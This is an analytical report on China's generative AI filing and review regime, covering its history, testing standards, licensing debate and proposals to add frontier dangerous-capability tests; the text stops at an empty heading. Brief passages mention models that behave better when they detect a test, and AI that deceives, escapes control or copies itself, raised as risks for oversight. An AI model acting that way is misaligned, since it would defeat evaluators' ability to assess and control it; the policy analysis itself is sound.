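# China's Generative AI Filing Regime as Evidence of Rapid State Review Capacity

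## What China's filing regime is and why it bears on AI safety

Companies in China that want to offer a generative AI service to the public must first put it through a government review called filing (*beian*, 备案). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the review. A company submits documents and test results, officials try out the model, and a service that satisfies them receives a public filing number. The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023.

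At the start of that year the CAC had no procedure for testing a chatbot before its release. By the end of August 2025 it had cleared 538 generative AI services, 192 of them since March (Cao, *China bolsters governance as AI usage, popularity rise*, China Daily, 2025). By 31 October 2026 the total had more than doubled to 1,245, according to the CAC's latest regular notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

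A common doubt about government oversight of advanced AI is that the technology changes in months, while ministries take years to hire experts and write procedures. China's filing regime seems to be evidence against this. But its officials check whether a chatbot's answers break rules on politics or discrimination, which is different work from testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The question is therefore whether the regime is evidence that a state can quickly build the capacity to review AI, and if so, what kind of capacity.

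### The regulator

The CAC is both a government agency and an office of the Chinese Communist Party. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces it to May 2011, when the State Council (China's cabinet) set up an internet office inside the propaganda system to clean up the web and manage online news. In 2014 the leadership merged that office with the staff of a new party group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping. A 2018 reorganisation listed it directly under the party's Central Committee as "a single institution with two nameplates". Its director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy director of the party's Central Propaganda Department. According to an interview in The Diplomat, *In a League of Its Own* (2023), the CAC's local offices also belong to both state and party, and the party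 connection gives the CAC more political weight than an ordinary ministry.

DigiChina's account of the ride-hailing company DiDi illustrates the CAC's weight. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market, the CAC opened a security review of the company, suspended new user sign-ups and soon afterwards ordered app stores to remove its apps. A year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The CAC was also unusually opaque for a Chinese regulator. As of 2022 it published neither its budget nor its internal structure, which makes it hard to find out how many people it has for any task, including AI review.

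### From online news to generative AI

The review of AI models grew out of rules about online speech. The law firm bulletin *China Issues Rule on Security Assessment of New Technologies* (Faegre Drinker, 2017) describes an early version, which applied only to online news and took effect on 1 December 2017. News providers had to carry out a security assessment when they adopted a new technology that could shift public opinion or mobilise people.

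From 30 November 2018, the CAC applied the same idea to internet services generally. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the rules require a company to assess itself or hire an outside body, then send a report to the local cyberspace office and the police. The company must report before it launches a new service, or a new technology that greatly changes an existing service's influence on the public. If an existing service has gained many users or spread unlawful material, the company has 30 working days to report. Officials review the report on paper, can order the company to repeat the assessment, and can inspect its premises. The assessment checklist covers real-name verification, user logs, measures against unlawful content, arrangements for helping the police and security services, and the risk of "losing control over social mobilization". The China Media Project, which studies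 Chinese media policy, thinks the rules address new technology because the authorities want to prepare for shocks to public opinion.

The recommendation algorithm rules followed on 1 March 2022. They govern the software that decides what users see in feeds and search results, and they created the algorithm registry, an online filing system. This time the filing came after launch. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), providers have ten working days from the start of the service to submit their information, and the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number if the file is complete. A separate article requires a security assessment but sets no date for it.

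The registry's public entries contain little information. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examined the registry's user manual and found that companies also had to name the datasets on which they had trained an algorithm and upload a self-assessment of its security. It found no sign that the government received the code. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the registry as a tool that regulators built for one purpose and then reused for the next technology. The original concern was news apps such as Toutiao, whose algorithms were taking over the choice of headlines from the party.

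That reuse began with the deep synthesis rules, in force from 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI law, extends filing to firms that supply the technology to other companies. It also requires a security assessment when a provider puts a new product or function online, and obliges app stores to check that providers have filed and completed the assessment. If officials find a serious risk, they can require a provider to suspend user registration or other services. The definition of deep synthesis already included question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules covered chatbots before China had any rule that named generative AI.

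The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, during the boom that followed ChatGPT (Ye, 2023, *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, Reuters). Article 6 of the draft required a company to submit a security assessment under the 2018 rules to the national regulator and file its algorithm before offering a generative AI product to the public (DigiChina, 2023, *Translation*). The draft also covered research and development.

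The final Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued on 10 July 2023, were milder than the draft. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Article 17 keeps the security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion, but it drops the draft's explicit wording about assessment before launch and cites only "relevant state provisions". Other articles require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and allow the authorities to order a suspension if a provider refuses to correct violations or the case is serious.

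Officials began testing models before release, although nothing in that text describes such testing. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous author Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. One of them said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

This history matters for any claim about speed because, by 2023, the CAC already had a five-year-old self-assessment routine, an online registry, local offices that knew the work and a legal test for deciding which services to examine. The new part was hands-on testing of the model, which the regulator added within months.

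### Which services the rules catch

Under each of these rules, the legal test is whether a service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" (translations vary slightly). Of these rules, only the 2018 ones specify which services qualify. They list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could incite people to particular actions.

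Nobody has written an equivalent definition for AI models. In practice, regulators apply the phrase to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and interfaces for outside users, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). Some of Bit Wise's contacts had even seen it extended to products for business customers. Because coverage depends on a service's audience, the phrase includes a weak chatbot with a public website but not a far stronger model that its developer uses only in-house.

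### Three procedures with similar names

English-language sources use "registration" for at least three different things, and the counts make little sense until one separates them.

| Procedure | Who goes through it | What officials examine | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Providers of recommendation, generative and other algorithms, and their technical suppliers | An online form and a self-assessment | 5,822 algorithms (November 2025) |
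| Large-model filing | Providers of public generative AI services | Documents, the company's own test results, and the model itself through test accounts | 1,245 services (October 2026) |
| Registration (*dengji*, 登记) | Applications that call a model with an existing filing | A lighter check by the local cyberspace office | 955 applications (October 2026) |

A company with a new chatbot normally starts with the algorithm registry, which Bit Wise's sources described as largely a formality, and then faces the large-model filing, which they described as much harder. Cao's figure of 538 refers to the large-model filing, though the article calls the services "registered". The registry's larger number is easy to mistake for a count of tested models, because generative AI now makes up nearly 88% of its entries, according to Pi and colleagues. Those entries are forms that companies have completed,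 so they are little evidence of how many models officials have tested.

### One word for safety and security

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It appears twice in the title of the national standard that sets out how companies should test a generative AI service. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the first as part of "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety" in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

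The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", so the "security assessment" in the 2018 rules could equally be translated as "safety assessment". A reader who saw only the second translation might think that China had been testing AI for safety for years, but the items on the 2018 checklist were user logs and content controls. Conversely, a Chinese document on *anquan* may well deal with accidents, misuse or loss of control even if the English version says "security". One therefore has to look at what an assessment tests to know which meaning applies.

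### Five parts of review capacity

Review capacity is a state's ability to examine AI systems, judge them soundly and act on those judgments as fast as new systems appear. It helps to separate legal authority, access to the model, technical skill, throughput and the power to stop a launch, because a regulator can have plenty of one and little of another. Overseeing a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) would place different demands on all five than content review does.

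The legal authority would have to depend on what a model can do. A developer may use its strongest system internally for months before releasing it to customers, and an accident or theft in that period could matter as much as a public release. Chinese law on generative AI does not cover that period. In April 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the rules by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, still listed purely internal use and research as outside the Interim Measures.

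A test account lets officials see roughly what an ordinary user would see, which is enough to find out whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer. Dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks or act outside human control, usually require more access. Testers may want a version that does not refuse requests, time to let the model work through long tasks with software tools, or permission to train it further to see what a determined user could get out of it. The duty under Article 19 of the Interim Measures to give inspectors "necessary technical, data, and other supports" might cover this access, but it was not written for such tests.

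Outside observers have been most doubtful about the regulators' technical skill. Sheehan and Du relay a report that employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. That is a single anecdote from before the generative AI rules, but four years later Pi and colleagues still called it uncertain whether the authorities could fully verify the detailed submissions they receive. Frontier oversight would require even more expertise. A trained reader can recognise a banned political statement, but it takes a biologist to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, and a specialist in evaluation to notice that a model behaves better when it detects a test.

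The filing numbers seem to bear most directly on how quickly the state can process reviews. The CAC cleared 133 services in September and October 2026 alone. In 2024, one of Bit Wise's lawyers had reported that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. A regulator of frontier models would face a shorter queue because few companies build them, but each review would take far more expert time, and the developer would be pressing to release before a rival did.

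The CAC has some power to stop a launch, whether or not the filing is called a licence, because it can withhold the filing number and app stores check for it. The DiDi case suggests that it will also act against a very large company. A frontier regulator would need to be willing to hold back a national champion's best model because of a test result, before any harm had occurred and perhaps while experts disagreed. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it would have to decide before publication, because an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

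## How a generative AI service gets approved, and whether approval is a licence

The Guangzhou city government publishes a guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, for local companies that have trained their own language model and want to offer the public a chatbot. It lists the documents they need and the order of the steps. Outsiders know less about what officials do once they receive the chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed in 2024, and they contradicted each other on several points. They also said the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience might no longer hold three months later.

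### From application to filing number

The company begins with the algorithm registry. It enters its own details on the CAC's filing website and, once officials have accepted them, enters the algorithm with four documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment, and a short description for the public.

Lawyers disagree on whether every chatbot needs this entry. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Fangda Partners, gives the example of a product with a generative model, a search function and a ranking function. It assigns the search and ranking functions to the algorithm registry and the generative model only to the large-model filing. Bit Wise's lawyers give a conflicting account, and the large share of generative entries in the registry supports theirs.

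The large-model filing takes place largely offline. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office, in this case Guangdong's, and receives an application form. It then tests its own service and puts together the rest of the file. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a filing guide supported by a Beijing law society and other legal bodies, lists the same core documents that Bit Wise's lawyers had named two years earlier:

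- a safety self-assessment report, with the results of the company's tests
- the service agreement that users accept
- the rules for the people who label the company's training data
- the list of keywords that the service blocks
- a set of test questions

Guangdong applicants also submit a privacy policy and describe their algorithm, training data and content moderation.

The company submits test accounts along with its documents. The Guangzhou guide calls for two kinds, one with the company's additional moderation rules and one without, so officials can see what the model produces with no outer filter. Ordinary users never get the unfiltered version, although the developer has still trained it to refuse certain requests.

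The provincial office reads the file and tests the chatbot. If the service fails, the office tells the company what to fix, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and reapplies. According to Bit Wise's lawyers, this can take several rounds of fine-tuning (further training to change how the model answers). The lawyers all expected officials to focus on forbidden content, but in 2024 the CAC had published nothing about the questions its testers ask.

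Once the province is satisfied, it sends the file to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A service that passes receives a filing number and a place on the public list, while one that fails at this stage has to start the filing again.

Registration is the lighter route for chatbots built on someone else's filed model. Guangzhou does not require a safety assessment report for registration, and the company receives a different kind of number.

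### What the company has to test

The self-assessment follows the Basic Safety Requirements, a standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The current version is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a recommended standard, which means it is not formally compulsory. According to Pi and colleagues, however, it serves in practice as the benchmark for the large-model filing.

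Its core is a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight risks concern content that violates "socialist core values". They include calls to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets and competing unfairly.
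- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, reputation, likeness and privacy.
- Two apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling or automatic control. They are answers that are grossly wrong and answers that are no help to the user.

No item names weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although a tester could count some answers about weapons under national security or terrorism.

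The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", which here covers the first four groups of risks, the company must not use that source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters all the data and checks the result, once by hand and once with software. Other rules require consent for personal information and a reasonable mix of domestic data with any foreign data.

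For the model itself, the company prepares a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each type of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company has considerable freedom over the rest. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The questions must cover every language and every type of output the service offers, such as text or images.

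| Check | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items of each data type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | – | 10% of each data type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, with software | 2,000 (same bank) | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
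| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

All the sizes and samples in the table are minimums. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. At least 90% of answers must be acceptable, so a model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before filtering, which may be why Guangzhou asks for a test account without the extra moderation.

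The last two rows of the table require opposite behaviour on many of the same topics. The questions that a model must refuse cover the 17 political and discrimination risks. The questions that it must not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. This second set prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot decline anything that sounds political, because the model has to tell a permitted question about Chinese history from a forbidden one. A specialised model may leave out topics that it does not deal with, but must then refuse questions about them.

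The company writes the questions, runs the tests and marks the answers. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not bar those questions from the final assessment. A company could therefore train its model on the same questions it uses to produce its reported test results. The main safeguard against this is the officials' own session with the chatbot.

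### What changed in 2025

TC260 released the first version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. The national standard followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its 31 risks, question bank sizes and pass marks are the same as those in CSET's translation of the 2024 text.

The largest addition is a long appendix on how to check each requirement. For example, to check intellectual property requirements, an assessor reads the company's policy, interviews the person in charge, puts test questions to the service and looks for a working complaints channel. The appendix also defines which results count as compliant. This makes it easier for two assessors to reach the same verdict, which a regulator with many offices needs. Under the 2024 version, a report could conclude that a service only partly met the requirements, which presumably left officials to decide whether that was good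 enough.

The new text also covers models that run on a phone or other device, and it requires companies to check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). It is looser in other respects. The list of risks was a formal part of the 2024 document but is now in an appendix marked "for reference", along with the question bank sizes and the refusal rates. Only the 90% mark for the model's answers remains in the main text.

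The 2025 text dropped several provisions of the 2024 version. The earlier version required a company that used another firm's foundation model to choose one with a filing, and to assess the supply chain for chips and software. It also included a sentence directing providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 text has no equivalent of that sentence, but its removal took nothing out of the assessment because no test was attached to it.

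In its introduction to the 2025 text, CSET doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. That doubt seems most justified for training data. An official with a test account can try out a chatbot in an afternoon, but must rely on the company's records to tell whether it sampled each data source before collecting from it.

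### Who does the work

Companies do most of the work in the approval process, and some also helped write the 2025 standard used to test them. Its drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, along with universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Involving the companies gave the state access to technical knowledge that its own officials may have lacked, but it also gave the companies under review some influence over how hard the tests would be.

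The 2024 standard allowed a company to hire a third party to carry out its self-assessment. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal assessments had to sign the report. The 2025 text omits this signing rule. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had also handed its own tests to outside agencies, though nobody could name the agencies and no official document confirms the claim. If they are right, contractors supply part of the expertise used to review filings, and a count of CAC staff would understate the regulator's capacity.

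The lawyers also disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded the documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide shows that Guangdong carries out a technical test before it forwards anything to Beijing, but practice may differ elsewhere. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) confirms only that companies complete both filing and registration through local cyberspace offices.

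In summer 2023, some lawyers expected the police to join the review, as they do under the 2018 rules on security assessments. A year later, Bit Wise found that the CAC was handling the filings alone.

### After launch

A filed service has to keep up its own controls. Under the 2025 standard, the company updates its keyword list at least once a week and its question banks at least once a month, employs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and suspends users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The 2024 version set the threshold for suspension at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the company now sets its own threshold and announces it.

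After an important update to the model, the company must repeat the safety assessment in-house, but the standard does not require it to send the new version back to officials. According to Pi and colleagues, a separate rule requires it to report any change to its filing information within 10 working days, and to cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. It is unclear how large an update must be before officials test the model again, though Bit Wise's lawyers said the CAC stays in touch with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

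The public can check some of this, because a Beijing notice carried by the financial news service 智通財經 (2025) tells providers of launched applications to show the name and filing number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product page. Companion chatbots face a further assessment under rules in force since July 2026. 解 and colleagues explain that providers of these chatbots must send the provincial office a security assessment at launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

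### Licence or registration

Bit Wise points out that two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described this process in nearly opposite terms. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. The state can keep a model from the public if Sheehan is right, but mostly just learns which models exist if Zhang is.

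The wording of the law supports Zhang. The Interim Measures use the term "filing" and refer to the recommendation algorithm rules, which let a provider file after launch. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and tests, which are the harder part of the process.

Descriptions of practice support Sheehan's view. Bit Wise concluded from the interviews that regulators get access to public-facing products before launch and can keep them offline. The Guangzhou guide calls the provincial step *shenpi* (审批), the ordinary Chinese term for official examination and approval. The Beijing filing guide describes filing as the link between research and market access. Pi and colleagues classify the whole system as "pre-market approval" and state that deploying a service without a number is illegal.

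The Guangzhou guide is the strongest of these sources because it is an official document for applicants and describes a test that they should expect and may not pass. The lawyers had seen the process themselves, but they spoke anonymously and in 2024. Pi and colleagues relied on rules, manuals and registry entries and did not observe officials at work.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because there are several procedures. Zhang's description fits the algorithm registry and the registration of applications that call a filed model. But for a company offering a public chatbot built on its own model, the large-model filing is effectively a licence.

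Subsidies also show that local governments do not regard a large-model filing and an algorithm registry entry as equivalent. Many Chinese cities and districts pay companies that complete a filing, and the Beijing guide lists the amounts. Wuxi offers up to 500,000 yuan for a first large-model filing and up to 50,000 for a registry entry. Zhuhai offers up to 250,000 and 20,000 yuan respectively, and Beijing's Tongzhou district up to one million and 200,000. Large models also cost more to build, which could explain some of the gap.

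It is an unusual licence, however. The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for officials and mentions no appeal. One of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may have to repeat this for a long time. Since applicants are delayed rather than refused, they have little to contest. Officials have not published what they test for, so they can add new tests without changing the law.

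### Enforcement and refusals

A licence also needs penalties for operating without one. Pi and colleagues list forced takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the individuals responsible. App stores do some of the enforcement. 解 and colleagues reported in August 2023 that a leading store had removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store cited the deep synthesis rules and told developers that their apps lacked the permits required to operate in China. Pi and colleagues add that some stores now ask for an algorithm registration number before they list a new app. They use that term loosely, so the stores may be checking for whichever of the two numbers is easier to get. App stores also cannot block a chatbot that runs on a website.

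The CAC itself appears to enforce the filing requirement selectively. According to Yin and colleagues, services without the required filing may face sweeps and takedowns, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. A small service that avoids illegal content could presumably run for some time without a filing number. The most serious example they give is the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, but that case concerns pornographic content, so it is weak evidence of how the state punishes a missing filing. Yin and colleagues also report that the CAC reviews products more cautiously if they depend on foreign software services or infrastructure, because these fall outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls that Chinese rules require.

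The refusal rate would be the best test of how strict the review is, but the CAC publishes only the services that succeed. The nearest substitute is a May 2024 estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36kr, cited by Bit Wise, that about 45% of China's 305 models had a filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to release them. Even if none of those 60 had a filing, more than 100 other models also lacked one. Some of their developers may have been stuck in rounds of retraining, while others may have sold only to businesses or never applied.

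## The view that this capacity would carry over to frontier models

Some researchers think that China could use the filing procedure to oversee frontier models, and that much of the system needed to do so already exists. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues make the most detailed case in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which they revised in 2026 as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Four of the six authors are at Chinese universities. One of them, Geng Hong of Fudan University, is probably the Hong Geng whom the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China list as a drafter of the 2025 Basic Safety Requirements.

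Zhang and colleagues' central idea is the frontier safety policy, a developer's written commitment to test its models for dangerous capabilities and take set precautions if it finds any. They suggest that China could make such policies compulsory and add dangerous-capability tests to the review before launch. Several Western companies already publish frontier safety policies.

### A plan for AI emergencies

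The proposal builds on China's system for handling earthquakes, epidemics and major accidents. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, and TC260 applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025.

Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as an exceptionally destructive event that persistently affects many people over a wide area, with losses at least as great as those of a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. They are mainly concerned that a model could help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, or that it could escape its developer's control, acquire resources and copy itself. A chatbot that gave thousands of forbidden political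 answers would not meet their definition, even if the CAC took it very seriously.

| Phase | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Companies set capability thresholds and plan precautions for each one. They share information about threats, open reporting channels to the government and help develop standard tests. |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test models regularly, including by measuring how much a model helps people beyond the tools they already have. They watch for suspicious queries, while authorities and computing providers look for AI that is copying itself. |
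| Response | Authorities or companies restrict access to a dangerous model, including access inside the company, or cut off its hardware. Experts vetted in advance repair vulnerable systems. |
| Evaluation and improvement | Investigators look for causes without assigning blame. Companies update their policies and rehearse past incidents and near misses. |

Frontier safety policies focus mainly on prevention and monitoring. The filing procedure takes place before launch, so it would help most at the same stages. Regulators would need new legal powers to restrict a model inside the company, because the Interim Measures do not cover purely internal use.

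### Where the new tests would go

Zhang and colleagues would mainly extend the Basic Safety Requirements. They would add a frontier safety policy to the documents companies must keep, and dangerous-capability tests to the self-assessment. In the policy, a company would at a minimum name several capability thresholds that its current model has not reached, and state what it will do when a model reaches them.

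They suggest a test suite that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published in July 2025. That month, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, also published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. One red line is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework names two existing sets of biology questions that developers can use to check for this. The laboratory also helped draft the 2024 version of the filing standard, according to CSET's translation.

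The paper leaves open who would set the thresholds. Developers could choose their own, as they do under the Californian law, or the state could require particular precautions at each threshold. The 2025 version of the paper gives New York's RAISE Act as an example of a stricter rule. The version of the act that the legislature passed that year included a ban on deploying any frontier model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

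In 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that China could encourage or require companies to adopt safety policies. They were more definite in their 2026 revision, proposing that "registry approval", their term for the large-model filing, could depend on adopting a policy and passing the tests. They also no longer suggested that companies report their results to the CAC, and didn't say who would receive them.

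They add that TC260 could instead write a separate standard for catastrophic risks, or that the national legislature could include the duty in a future AI law. A model law by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences already includes risk assessments before and during deployment.

The paper cites the sentence on long-term risks in the 2024 requirements as a precedent. It calls that document a draft, but TC260 had released it as a finished technical document. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, found that the sentence was missing from the draft national standard of May 2024, three months later. The precedent therefore shows that the committee had these risks in mind but chose to leave them out of the national standard.

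### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises, the case for carrying the review over to frontier models runs as follows:

1. The CAC already has legal authority over launches.
2. It already gets access to a model before the public does.
3. Companies already run tests that the state prescribes, and document the results.
4. The same standard can take in tests for dangerous capabilities.
5. The added cost would therefore be small.

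The first three claims concern the existing regime and are largely true for public services. Zhang and colleagues say the Interim Measures require companies to pass an assessment before release, but the final text is vaguer, and the testing rests on practice. This may even help their argument, since officials can add tests without amending a law. Bit Wise drew a similar lesson from the power to block a launch, and thought licensing could become a stronger instrument than simple registration for governing future frontier risks.

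The evidence that companies run the required tests is also good. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells content-compliance services, advises clients to exceed the standard because provincial offices often demand higher scores. According to Bit Wise's account of the standard, NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. Industry insiders said almost no developer had hired an outside agency for the assessment. The documents are less reliable evidence of what happened during training. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing thought companies could use non-compliant data and hide it from regulators.

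The claim that dangerous-capability tests can be added to the standard is a prediction, but some evidence supports it. The 2025 standard is explicitly meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a change to its tests would directly affect the filing procedure. NetEase's advice suggests that officials can also ask for more than the written minimum. TC260 took about five months to turn a preliminary draft of the 2024 document into the final version, and the national standard took effect about a year and a half after its May 2024 draft. New tests might take a similar time to add once experts had agreed on them.

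The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, which would have to comply with such a requirement, but none from DeepSeek. The report does not represent the position of any company or government, so it is evidence that the idea is acceptable in these circles, but not that the CAC plans to adopt it.

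The expertise could come from outside the CAC. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But the prediction holds only if the standard includes the new tests and someone can tell whether a company ran them well. Experience screening models for forbidden answers may not teach that skill.

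The low cost is also a prediction, and it depends on the previous one. The reasoning is that a state that can make hundreds of companies filter their training data and write thousands of test questions can also make a few frontier developers write a policy and run another set of tests. China could draw on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Californian law, which both describe what such a policy should contain.

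This argument is persuasive about the power to compel companies, but less persuasive about the expense of testing. Zhang and colleagues list three kinds of dangerous-capability test: questions about dangerous knowledge, long tasks that a model carries out step by step, and studies of how much a model helps human participants. A bank of biology questions could easily be added to the existing ones. A study with human participants needs recruits, a comparison group and people qualified to judge the results, and it could delay a launch considerably. The paper gives no cost estimate for any of the three.

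The CAC may also be reluctant to add work. In August 2024 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and reduce companies' compliance costs. In the same statement, which Bit Wise quotes, he promised better standards for classifying and grading models, for safety testing and for emergency response. A grading system could satisfy both aims by lightening the review for ordinary chatbots and reserving the expensive tests for a few frontier models.

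### A tool that regulators can reuse

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives a more general reason to expect review capacity to carry over. Sheehan compares the algorithm registry to scaffolding. Once it exists, a ministry can write it into any new rule and change the questions on the form, so each rule is easier to make than the last. Using the registry also brings officials into contact with companies and shows them what they don't understand, and they can then train or hire people to fill those gaps.

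Sheehan separates the structure of a rule from its content. A disclosure form or a model audit can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight in another. If he is right, the political purpose of China's content review does not by itself prevent the state from using the same tools for weapons risks.

The sequence of Chinese rules fits his argument well. The recommendation algorithm rules came out at the end of 2021, four years after the party had turned against ByteDance's news apps. The deep synthesis rules also took years. According to an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, face-swap videos had alarmed the public, and the concern moved through the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020 while regulators relied on stopgap measures. The government finalised the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then produced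 the Interim Measures in less than eight months.

The drafters moved that fast partly because ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, but also because the registry let them cover filing in a single article.

The hands-on tests that the CAC then added are even better evidence for the optimistic view, because the CAC introduced a new kind of test with hardly any change in the legal wording and could do so again. However, those tests dealt with online content, which the CAC had policed for years, so it already had most of the relevant knowledge.

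Sheehan and Du draw a parallel with China's first attempts to control the internet and social media. Those attempts looked clumsy, and observers often called them futile, but officials tightened their control as they came to understand the industry. On this reading, stories about regulators who needed metaphors to understand an algorithm describe an early stage and are weak evidence of how capable the CAC will become.

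Sheehan thinks the CAC may struggle to keep its leading role once regulation moves beyond online content to areas such as frontier research, and he names the Ministry of Science and Technology as one body that could gain influence. Another ministry could easily adopt the registry's forms, but it would not automatically get the CAC's local offices or its experience with test accounts. Sheehan also leaves open whether the information in the registry is useful to regulators.

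Frontier testing may also develop outside the filing procedure. A later Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) describes China as trying to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation, and describes a strong network of evaluators as critical to that effort. Such evaluators could supply expertise to a future licensing system, or give the authorities a reason to think one is unnecessary.

### What Chinese developers do not yet do

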